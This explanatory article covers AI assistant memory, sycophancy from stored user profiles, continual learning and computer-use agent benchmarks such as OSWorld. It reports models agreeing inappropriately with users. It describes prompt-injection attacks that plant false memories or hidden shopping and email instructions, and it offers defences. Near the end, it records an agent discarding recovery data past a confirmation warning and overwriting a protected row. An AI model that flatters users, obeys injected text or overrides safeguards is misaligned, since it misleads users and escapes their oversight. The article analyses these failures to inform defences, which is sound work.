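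LongMemEval also tests memory only for things that somebody said. *Beyond Recall* reports that a system can lead on LongMemEval and still score near the bottom of the paper's own test, which measures whether a system has grasped how a particular person reasons. An assistant that can recall the dates of the Singapore trip may still be unable to predict how its user would choose between a cheap hotel and a quiet one.

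Newer tests examine what happens to a memory after the software has stored it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a test that requires answers to combine facts from several chats without using any that later chats have made invalid. It tests both models that read the full history and six separate memory systems. *MemOps* (2026) checks individual operations on memories, so it can distinguish a system that never detected a change from one that recorded the change but failed to use it. A single score for right answers doesn't separate these failures, which need different fixes.

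Facts can become outdated in two ways. If the user says that the trip has moved to August, the history contains both dates and the system has to use the one given most recently. LongMemEval tests this with its questions about changed information. If July ends without the user saying anything, the system has to work out from the calendar that the trip is over. OpenAI's test of time-dependent requests covers this case, which a plain list of notes cannot handle unless the model compares each note with today's date.

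### Does a stored profile make a model more agreeable?

A model that has a user's opinions in its context window can easily repeat them back. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Because some agreement is correct, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model accepts a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, designed to tempt a model into agreeing, and labelled the claims in advance by how well founded they were. A language model graded the replies, and its verdicts matched human ones about 92% and 93% of the time in two checks.

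Fourteen models received the same messages after different kinds of text. A profile of the user placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier chats with personal content also raised it, even when they came from a different person. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so the length of the added text does not explain the increase. The effect seems to come partly from information about the particular user and partly from personal conversation in general.

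Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support in three collections of human judgments for another explanation, that models flatter because people reward flattery during training. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points, and this preference was often strongest where the user was right.

How software turns chats into notes also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that read the earlier chats, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories, plausibly because it drops context. If a user claims that a vaccine is dangerous and the assistant explains why it is safe, a note that the user distrusts the vaccine keeps the claim without the correction.

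The effect varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally links memory profiles to more agreement with the user, but information about the user did not increase agreement in OpenAI's GPT 5.1. So a developer can probably prevent much of the problem without removing memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models and report a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy. Each test gave the model 4 to 16 memories, including some about the user's beliefs or identity, and a neutral question that these should not affect. But a search program generated many combinations of memories and questions and favoured those that made models fail, and people then checked the selected ones for realism. The result shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it is weak evidence of how often the weakness appears in ordinary use. The seven-point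 increase is a better guide to the average effect of a profile, though it also comes from messages written to invite agreement.

A user who suspects flattery can ask the same question without memory and compare the answers. Gemini has a button for this, "Try without personalization", and ChatGPT users can open a temporary chat and select Unpersonalized. People who never suspect flattery won't make this comparison, so the models themselves need to handle the problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends that a model take account of the user's views, for example in a political discussion, and also bring in other views where appropriate.

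### Facts in the wrong place

A true and current memory can still do harm if it is used in the wrong conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one part of a person's life inappropriately influences an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%, on test cases that the same kind of search had selected. In some of the worst cases, memories of school and upbringing affected answers about health. Relevant memories do not count as leakage, even if they come from another area of life. For example, someone with a heart condition would want the assistant to consider it when helping them plan a trip.

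An assistant could avoid all these failures by ignoring its memories, so Pulipaka and colleagues added 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage and sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. Across the 18 models, how well a model used helpful memories was only weakly related to how often it misused memories, so a developer who wants fewer intrusions need not expect an equal loss of usefulness.

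Assistants have the strongest reason to forget information that would be embarrassing or damaging in the wrong setting. By default, Claude does not store facts about health, religion, politics, ethnicity or similar subjects. Users can change this, and Claude then displays a notice each time it saves such a fact. It never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Under the default setting, a user with a nut allergy may have to mention it in every new chat about cooking, which is the kind of repetition that memory should prevent. Gemini, by contrast, remembers a lactose intolerance and avoids recommending milk products. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if a user shares it.

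Another safeguard is to separate memories by context. Claude gives each project its own memory, and ChatGPT has a similar option, so facts about a legal dispute can stay out of a chat about a birthday party. Gemini users can turn off personalisation for a single chat, but Gemini can still use memories from that chat in other chats unless it is a temporary chat. All of these controls require users to decide in advance which conversations to keep separate.

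### Memories of things that never happened

An assistant can also accept a memory that it does not have. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests this with questions that assume plausible but false variants of a user's stored memories. For example, a user with a stored note about Singapore might ask for a restaurant like the one they enjoyed in Bangkok. A model that accepts the false premise will probably make up details, and a system that learns from past chats could then store them as memories.

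But a missing note does not prove the user wrong. ChatGPT's memory does not keep every detail of every conversation, so the visit to Bangkok may have happened in a chat that left no note. The model should say it has no record of the visit and ask about it.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. A web page, shared file or email can contain text that a model follows as if it came from its user, an attack known as prompt injection. If the text leads the assistant to save a false statement, such as that the user prefers a certain company's products, the software may include that statement in later chats until someone finds it, whereas an ordinary injection affects only one conversation. If the assistant is connected to a mailbox, strangers can send it such text by email. When chats share their memory with an agent, a false entry can also influence what the agent does.

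Users can see everything saved in Claude's memory by reading its list of entries. In ChatGPT, a list of sources under an answer can lead back to the chat, file or email the answer used, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not include everything that shaped the response.

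## Can a deployed model learn from experience?

Product memory gives a model text to read and leaves its weights as they were. A new employee also gets text to read, but after a month of work the employee has changed too. Suppose a firm takes on an AI assistant to process invoices from its suppliers. In the first month, the assistant could pick up three kinds of thing:

- **A fact in context.** Someone writes in the morning that the finance director is away until Friday. The model can take this into account while the message is in its context window.
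- **A fact in the notes.** A file records that invoices above £5,000 need a second signature. This helps only if the software or the model fetches the note at the right moment.
- **A skill.** An experienced clerk senses that an invoice is wrong before being able to say why, and copes with cases that no rule mentions.

Existing assistants can do the first two. The third is closest to what people mean by learning on the job. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for this kind of lasting improvement after a model's release.

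### What can a note carry?

A note is useful if someone can put the lesson into words and the assistant later recognises that it applies. The second condition is often harder to meet. *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, a GPT-4-era post on the blog amistrongeryet, gives the example of a household waiting for a repair technician. Somebody remembers that the last technician had trouble parking, so the family leaves its parking space free. Nobody would have thought to look that up, and a search for notes about technicians might just as easily return the last technician's name.

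The post also complained that models could not edit or delete what they had stored, which Claude can now do.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts that the first condition is met either. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written instructions about what went wrong. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions get. He saw something similar in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which replaces a long session with a summary when it runs out of room. After summarizing, it often undid improvements he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

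The saxophone comparison overstates the problem for work done in text. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for about the first four paragraphs and became good once it had seen how he rewrote them. Everything the model had learned was in the transcript, so a new chat that began with the full transcript would start from the same place. Notes fail here mainly because they are much shorter than the experience they replace.

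Researchers are therefore trying to write better notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an earlier system, ReasoningBank, in which a model judges each attempt at a task and the software stores general lessons from both successes and failures. ReasoningBank reportedly improved performance on web and coding tests. *Learning on the Job* studies agents with frozen weights that learn from the feedback ordinary work produces, and tests whether notes made with one model help another. This matters to firms because they will probably change models several times while work such as processing invoices stays much the same.

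### Why do developers freeze the weights?

The alternative to notes is to keep training the model on what happens at work. The main obstacle is that new training can overwrite old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a model with only two weights.

Take a tiny model that predicts how many signatures an invoice needs. It starts from w₁ for any invoice and adds w₂ if the supplier is foreign. It has already learned that foreign invoices need two signatures, with both weights at 1. Now it has to learn that domestic invoices need none. At each step, training changes a weight by

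−η × (prediction − target) × x,

where η is a small step size and x is 1 if the weight contributed to the prediction and 0 if it did not.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Foreign invoice (should be 2) | Domestic invoice (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After domestic invoices only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After both kinds together | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on domestic invoices lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x is 0 for that weight. The model now gets foreign invoices wrong, although the new training did not include any. This happens because the new examples contain no information about the old rule, not because the model lacks capacity, since the last row shows that two weights can hold both rules.

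Each of a language model's billions of weights contributes to many abilities, so training on new examples can make it forget old ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that researchers first saw this forgetting in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence it is worse in larger language models. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, as in the last row of the table, but then they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

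A second reason for freezing the weights is cost. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, so giving each of a million customers a separate copy would require a million terabytes. At present, customers share one file, and a server can process many of their requests together.

The third reason is safety. A model that learned from every conversation could pick up bad behaviour from users who deliberately taught it. It would also change after its developer had tested it. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that goes on learning. The following month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI systems safe.

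### Changing a few weights, or many of them slightly

One way to limit the damage is to limit the change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The weights of one layer might form a grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces it with

W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. A provider can afford to store one such addition per customer, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

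Google already lets business customers tune Gemini with LoRA on its Vertex AI platform. But somebody has to collect the examples and start the training, so it is more like taking a course than learning on the job. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) lets far more of the weights change, but only slightly. Developers often round weights to save memory, so each stored code stands for a small range of values. The method keeps every weight within the range of its code, so rounding the updated model reproduces the file the developer released. Across a sequence of six tasks, all 1.4 billion weights the method applied to still rounded to their original codes.

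The experiment also measured forgetting. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned in the first task. When it rehearsed earlier material alongside each new task, it retained 84.8%. Across all 3,000 facts, however, the model with rehearsal recalled only 31.0%, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on everything at once. Since the model with rehearsal kept most of what it learned, it must have failed to learn many of the facts in the first place.

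General ability also declined. Over the whole cycle, scores on three standard tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The score on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, fell by 13.7 points, including 8.2 after the first task. A firm would be unlikely to accept these losses for an assistant that remembers a third of its supplier list.

Storing a fact in a model's weights doesn't ensure that the model can use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3 models learned twenty facts one after another, each written into weights that the earlier ones had already changed. The models could recite a new fact more easily than use it. An assistant like this might quote the £5,000 rule correctly and then pass an invoice for £7,000 with one signature. Whatever the training method, varied examples helped the models apply a fact to new questions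 more than repeating the same example did.

### Layers that learn while reading

A more radical approach builds learning into the network, so that some of its weights change during use. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, puts a small memory module next to a frozen main model. The module predicts what comes next and changes its own weights when the input is surprising. Surprise is a natural trigger because, under the rule in the invoice example, the size of each change depends on the prediction error, so a strange invoice changes the weights a lot and a routine one hardly at all.

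Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this to a hierarchy of layers. The fast layers update immediately, while the slow ones stay stable, which preserves what the model already knows. Similarly, in the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex adjusts gradually. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

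HOPE had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the estimated size of Gemini 3 Pro. Tests showed that it forgot less, but not that it could acquire a new skill in a real setting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the model was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu also objected that people still had to feed such systems neatly prepared data. An employee, by contrast, has to work out which of a month's messy experiences contain a lesson. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, doubted that the method would be enough for continual learning.

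Test-time training, a related approach, adjusts a model's weights for the task at hand, before or while the model answers. If the software then discards the changes, the model starts the next task without what it learned from this one. To keep that learning, a firm would need the provider to save the altered weights and load them each time.

### Moving lessons from the window into the weights

The third route takes advantage of the fact that models already learn well within a conversation. Suppose the assistant handles invoices correctly when a month of notes is in its context window. The software can have it process several hundred sample invoices with the notes present, and then train a copy to give the same answers without them. Researchers call this context distillation. If c is the notes, q a question and a an answer, training looks for new weights θ′ such that

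P(a | q; θ′) ≈ P(a | c, q; θ),

where θ is the old weights and P is the probability that the model gives the answer.

This would supply the step that Aschenbrenner's essay described as missing in 2024. The model produces its own practice material, so nobody has to write out the right answers, and the material can be as varied as the Qwen3 experiment suggests it should be. But the copy can learn only what the original can do when given the notes, and it also learns the original's mistakes. Changing the weights also makes forgetting a problem again.

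Jack Clark reports in his newsletter that Noeri, a start-up, has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning after release. The company draws on its founders' work on test-time training and on self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. Clark notes that it gives few technical details.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With weeks of the year left, that has not happened in any of the main chat assistants, which still rely on stored text and separate training jobs.

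### Does this hold back automation?

Patel argued in June 2025 that it does, and the argument became the standard case for expecting slow progress. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models do not improve in this way. A user can rewrite the prompt, but otherwise has to accept the abilities the model came with.
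3. Nothing available makes up for this. Summaries lose the subtle lessons, and reinforcement learning needs a purpose-built training environment for each small part of a job.
4. Models can therefore do many tasks passably without being able to hold a job. If progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.
5. There was no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models, so a solution would take years.

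For the last step, he gave even odds on 2032 as the year when an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. His evidence came largely from his own work. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at these text-only jobs.

Patel did not think the delay made AI less important in the long run. Copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs, so one system would in effect be learning every job at once. But in December 2025 he expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He thought the laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that matching how humans learn on the job might take another five to ten years.

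Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the third premise in a comment under Patel's essay. He wrote that people may well learn on the job by something like reinforcement learning, noticing when a piece of work went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, models could do the same but were worse at it because they judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each example. He saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought that fairly simple fine-tuning would probably fix the models' performance on the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made it an easy feature to use.

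He also questioned the first premise. In software engineering, models at that time did worse than people who had only three hours for a task. That is too short for much learning on the job, so something else had to be holding the models back.

### Could reading and retraining be enough?

In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei about this in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that models might not need to learn as employees do. He said that broad training already gives them more knowledge than any one person has, and that a context window of a million tokens holds what someone would need days or weeks to read. He described learning within the window as a weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job. He thought broad training and learning within the window might together be enough, and he saw a good chance that continual learning would also be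 solved within a year or two.

His best evidence was programming. A new engineer may need six months to get to know a firm's code, whereas the model reads it into its context window and starts work. Claude Code's customers seldom complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what programmers have done, and most jobs leave no such record.

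Amodei expected the model to assemble one for those jobs. A model working as a video editor, with control of a computer, could watch the old interviews, study the history of edits, read what viewers had written and ask the staff questions. That also seems plausible for the firm's invoices, since the old ones are on file with the decisions about them, but less plausible where the reasons for a decision were never recorded.

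The length of the context window is another difficulty. Aschenbrenner equates a working week with 240,000 tokens. At that rate, six months of thought comes to about 6.2 million tokens, roughly six times the capacity of a one-million-token window. Amodei regarded lengthening the window as an engineering problem, mainly one of training on long texts and finding enough processor memory to serve them.

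Frequent retraining is the other substitute. Another comment under Patel's essay, from a writer of the AI 2027 forecast, suggests that developers might fine-tune the model every week and eventually every day, with more and more data from real work, until a cleaner method replaced this clumsy one. Rehearsal would help limit forgetting. But if everyone shares the retrained model, the firm has to allow its invoices to be used as training data, and lessons specific to one office may not help the others.

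Lessons stored in weights also don't last long if the model is soon replaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), asked what would happen to them when the model resets every two months. A LoRA addition works only with the model it was trained for. The successor can use the notes and the old invoices, so this simpler kind of memory is more durable than it looks.

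### Why did Patel change his mind?

On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

The first reason was mathematics, where in about three years models had gone from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. The second was that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models are good at. A laboratory can test whether a new method makes training more efficient, and it matters little whether anyone understands why. The third was that the acceleration had begun. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined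 tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

These reasons do not include any claim that models can now learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), eleven days later, Patel repeated that lacking this ability makes models less productive, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He still held the first four premises but had given up the fifth. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he had seen only two possibilities: either models would soon learn for themselves, which would make it pointless to train them in one skill after another, or AGI was not close. He now saw a third possibility, that training in one narrow skill, AI research, might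 produce systems that find the missing method for learning on the job.

His critics had told him something similar in June 2025. The AI 2027 writer expected automated programming to make flexible learning arrive sooner, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn from as few examples as the best people do.

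The argument now depends on whether a laboratory can measure and improve a model's ability to learn. Cindy Wu objected on X that defining a good measure is most of the work. Patel answered with examples, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Retention of 3,000 facts is a similar measure, and researchers can run such tests overnight. But Patel's own standard is an editor who has come to understand a programme and its audience over six months, which takes six months to check and has no agreed score.

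## How well can assistants use a computer?

Amodei expected a model to learn a video editor's job from old interviews and past edits, which assumes it can open those files and operate the editing software. ChatGPT could not have done this in 2024. Models can now operate ordinary programs, and the best score higher than people on short tasks. On office jobs that take a person an hour or two, they tend to do much of the work but get part of it wrong.

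### From screenshot to click

When a model uses a computer, the software around it takes a picture of the screen and gives this to the model along with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a point 640 pixels from the left and 212 from the top. The software clicks there, waits for the program to respond and takes another picture. Moving a dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday might go like this:

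1. The first picture shows a calendar, and the model clicks on the appointment.
2. The next picture shows the appointment's details, and the model clicks on the date.
3. The model types Thursday's date and clicks Save.
4. The last picture shows the appointment on Thursday, so the model reports that it has finished.

The third step contains two actions. Some systems let a model send several actions together, which saves taking a picture after each one. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions per job in 103 rounds.

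The model receives no information between screenshots. In one of these tests, an advertisement drifted across a hotel website. By the time a model had located the Close button, the button had moved and the click missed. Reasoning for longer doesn't help, because it increases the delay.

### When is code better than clicking?

Many programs also accept commands from other software through an application programming interface, or API. With a calendar's API, one command could move the dentist's appointment, and the reply would confirm the new date. Writing code is much quicker than clicking when 5,000 rows of a spreadsheet need the same change.

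But some programs have no API or only a partial one, and a firm has to pay somebody to set up each connection. An agent that works through the screen can use the programs the staff already have. TechRadar suggests that GPT-6 Astra could let businesses do without some of these custom connections.

Agents often use both code and the screen. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the screen. In one job, the agent had to add approved purchases to an order form in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left the form's structure intact but missed an approval. Another job called for an animated slide with editable objects, but GPT-5.5 produced a series of finished images instead.

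Writing code is therefore better when the result is plain data that the agent can check. Working through the screen is slower, but it is safer when the result has to work as a normal document in a particular program.

### How did models learn to find the right button?

To use a screen, a model has to choose a sensible next action and locate the item to click on. Researchers call the second skill grounding. A model may correctly choose to save a document but click beside the icon.

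Developers teach grounding by training models on screenshots labelled with the position of each button, menu and field. Web pages are a convenient source because a browser can provide the position of every element it draws. To teach whole tasks, developers record people using computers and train the model to predict the next click or keystroke. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributes the success of that year's leading models mainly to large collections of such recordings. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, as they do in mathematics, with a program that checks the result, such as whether the right file is in the right folder.

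XLANG Lab's results suggest that models' computer use in 2025 was limited by grounding, the ability to find the right elements on a screen. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 alone completed at most 23.0% of the tasks in the lab's test. A system that combined o3 with GTA1, a model trained for grounding, completed 53.1%, although it probably had other advantages too.

Grounding has improved since then. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find small items in crowded professional software. OpenAI reports a score of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still misses about one item in fourteen, so an agent needs to check the next screenshot to see whether its click had the intended effect.

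### Why didn't passing the human score settle the matter?

In April 2024, XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld, a test of how well AI agents use a computer. It has 369 tasks in real programs, including a web browser, a word processor and an image editor. The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to the same state before every attempt. When the agent stops, a program checks the result, for example by opening the saved document. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best model tested completed 12.2%.

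Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet later scored 22.0%, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*, and by July 2025 the best system had reached 60.8%. Future Humanism (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human score in March 2026 with 75%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August and 90.2% for the leading agent.

These scores come from two versions of the test. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 working hours checking the tasks before the first release, but users still reported about 300 faults. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs, and the checking program rejected one of two reasonable ways to handle the blank line between them. About ten people spent two months repairing the test, and XLANG Lab released the new version in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified.

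The human score comes from the original study. People would probably score higher on the repaired version too, since it accepts more correct solutions. GPT-5.4's lead of less than three points is therefore weak evidence that it had overtaken people. A score of 86% or 90% is much stronger evidence.

The repairs also left some faults in place. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five tests. Two language models judged every case, and people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. Of the 57 failures from OSWorld-Verified, eight were correct solutions that the checker had rejected, and two came from broken tasks, one of which asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

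So 17.5% of the OSWorld runs marked as failures had actually succeeded. If the same were true of Fable 5's failures, its score would rise from 86.0% to about 88.5%. But Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not estimate how often a checker accepts bad work.

OSWorld's more serious limitation is that its tasks are short. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and few involve more than one or two programs. A high score shows that an agent can change a setting or reformat a document, but it is weak evidence that the agent can do work that depends on information from several places.

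Final results can also hide mistakes along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Models' mistakes included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and its partners introduced in June 2026, replaces short tasks with 108 longer jobs. The median job takes skilled people about 1.6 hours. Most of the jobs come from trained annotators who studied tutorials and tried out the software, and only a few from interviews with people who do such work for a living.

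Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites for the test, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. This avoids the problems caused by websites that changed in the first OSWorld. New messages can arrive while the agent is working, and a simulated user can answer its questions. Programs do most of the grading, while a language model decides about 12% of the total score.

Jobs have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI distinguishes a strict score, which is the share of jobs in which every checkpoint passes, from a partial score, which is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. An agent that passes 20 of a job's 25 equally weighted checkpoints gets 80% for that job under partial scoring and zero under strict scoring.

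One job asks the agent to claim travel costs for someone who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford University. The instruction says where to look but leaves out most of the details. A recorded attempt took 493 steps, including these:

| Step | Program | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Word processor | Read the account codes and the rules for attachments |
| 10 | Email | Found messages about the conference, flights and two Airbnb stays |
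| 102 | Email | Opened the receipt for the second stay |
| 139 | Expense system | Looked up the employee number and cost centre in an old claim |
| 249 | Bank | Compared the charges with the receipts |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a script that put pictures of the evidence into three documents |
| 290 | Expense system | Began filling in the new claim |
| 492 | Expense system | Submitted five expenses with the attachments |

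Even a single receipt takes some care. The second Airbnb receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The agent has to use the total and check it against the bank record. An email can also arrive during the job that changes the task, and the agent may need to ask the user about conflicting evidence.

The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76 but failed under strict scoring. The agent entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well return such a claim, but correcting it would take much less time than starting again.

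### What goes wrong in longer jobs?

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests. It completed 20.6% of the jobs, with a partial score of 54.8%, though it had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. The two models made similar progress, but Opus 4.8 more often finished a job without an error.

Longer jobs were harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes. Yuan and colleagues compared models by job length, and none completed a job that takes people more than 163 minutes.

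Yuan and colleagues read the records and concluded that agents failed more often because they lost track of what the job required than because they couldn't click or write code, which was seldom the problem. An agent might forget a file format the user had specified, or keep following a rule after it had changed.

In the purchasing job, the manager first limits hardware purchases to $1,000. While the agent is working, a message raises the limit to $2,000 and names a different supplier. Another message makes an exception for a camera that an earlier rule had excluded. An agent that reads the rules only once will fill in the form using outdated rules. The agent has to notice each message, work out which entries it affects and change them.

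Agents also sometimes guessed when they should have asked. In one visa application, the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. Some weaker models submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped and asked for better evidence, then questioned the replacement certificate because it had the same account number and deposit date as the first.

Many errors went uncorrected because the agents checked their work too little. Verification made up 9.8% of their activity, and recovering from or repairing mistakes made up less than 7% for every model. Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the shorter tests, where poor planning and missed feedback caused more of the real failures than misplaced clicks did.

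Some of Yuan and colleagues' other results suggest that visual perception still matters more than this implies. Of the jobs that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. One job was to put black boxes over the spiders in a 19-second game video. The agent wrote a working script and kept the video at the right length, but it estimated the spiders' positions from a few still images. At one point, the box was on the right while the spider was on the left.

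### How much had scores improved by December 2026?

The latest results aren't all directly comparable because the test has had several versions and some developers report only an offline subset of tasks that work without internet access. Steel, a company that collects published scores, warns that the June and August versions differ in both tasks and grading. The table separates results by test conditions.

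| Test conditions | Model | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, original run | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Full test, Snorkel AI's table | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Version 2.0, offline subset | Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |
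| Version 2.1, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 81.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 87.2% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% |

The highest strict score, 44.3%, appears in *OSWorld 2.0*, a table by Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the test. This is more than double the best result in June, but it needs some caution. The same table has another entry for Opus 5 at maximum effort, at only 31.4%. The change of version may explain the difference. Even at the higher score, the model left an error in more than half of the jobs.

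The figures for version 2.1 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives only partial scores. Astra scores 79.5% on version 2.1 and 72.6% on the earlier offline subset. Because this is the same model, the difference of about seven points must come from changes to the test or to how developers ran it. Comparing Fable 5.2's 89.3% with Opus 4.8's 54.8% would therefore exaggerate the progress since June.

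A partial score of 89.3% also doesn't measure how many jobs an agent will finish. A model could get about that score by completing 89% of the jobs perfectly and failing the rest entirely, or by making a small mistake in every one. An employer would much prefer the first model, because somebody would have to look for an error in every file the second one produced.

Newer tests cover more kinds of device. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes one from late November that includes Windows, macOS and phones as well as Ubuntu, the version of Linux used in much of the earlier testing. Agents still did much worse than people on its long tasks, and their ability varied between platforms.

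### Instructions hidden on the screen

An agent that reads a screen may follow instructions that strangers have put there. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, can also plant a false memory. Suppose a user asks for a plain kettle under £30, and one shop's page includes a line in pale grey letters telling AI assistants to add the matching toaster to the basket. The user's request and the picture of the page end up in the same context window, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat only the request as an instruction, so it may add the toaster. A more harmful instruction might tell the agent to forward private email.

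Developers train models to ignore such text, but models sometimes obey it anyway, so other safeguards are needed. One is for the software to ask the user for confirmation before the agent buys something, sends a message or deletes a file. Another is to limit the agent's permissions to the accounts, folders and websites that the job requires. For example, an agent without access to a payment card can add items to a shopping basket but can't pay for them.

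These safeguards have to be out of the agent's reach. In one of Yuan and colleagues' jobs, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced a presentation program to close. When the program offered to recover the document, the agent chose to discard the recovery data, then clicked through a second window asking for confirmation. That warning would have made a person stop and think, but it offered no protection because the agent could dismiss it. A useful confirmation has to go to the user through a channel that the agent can't operate.

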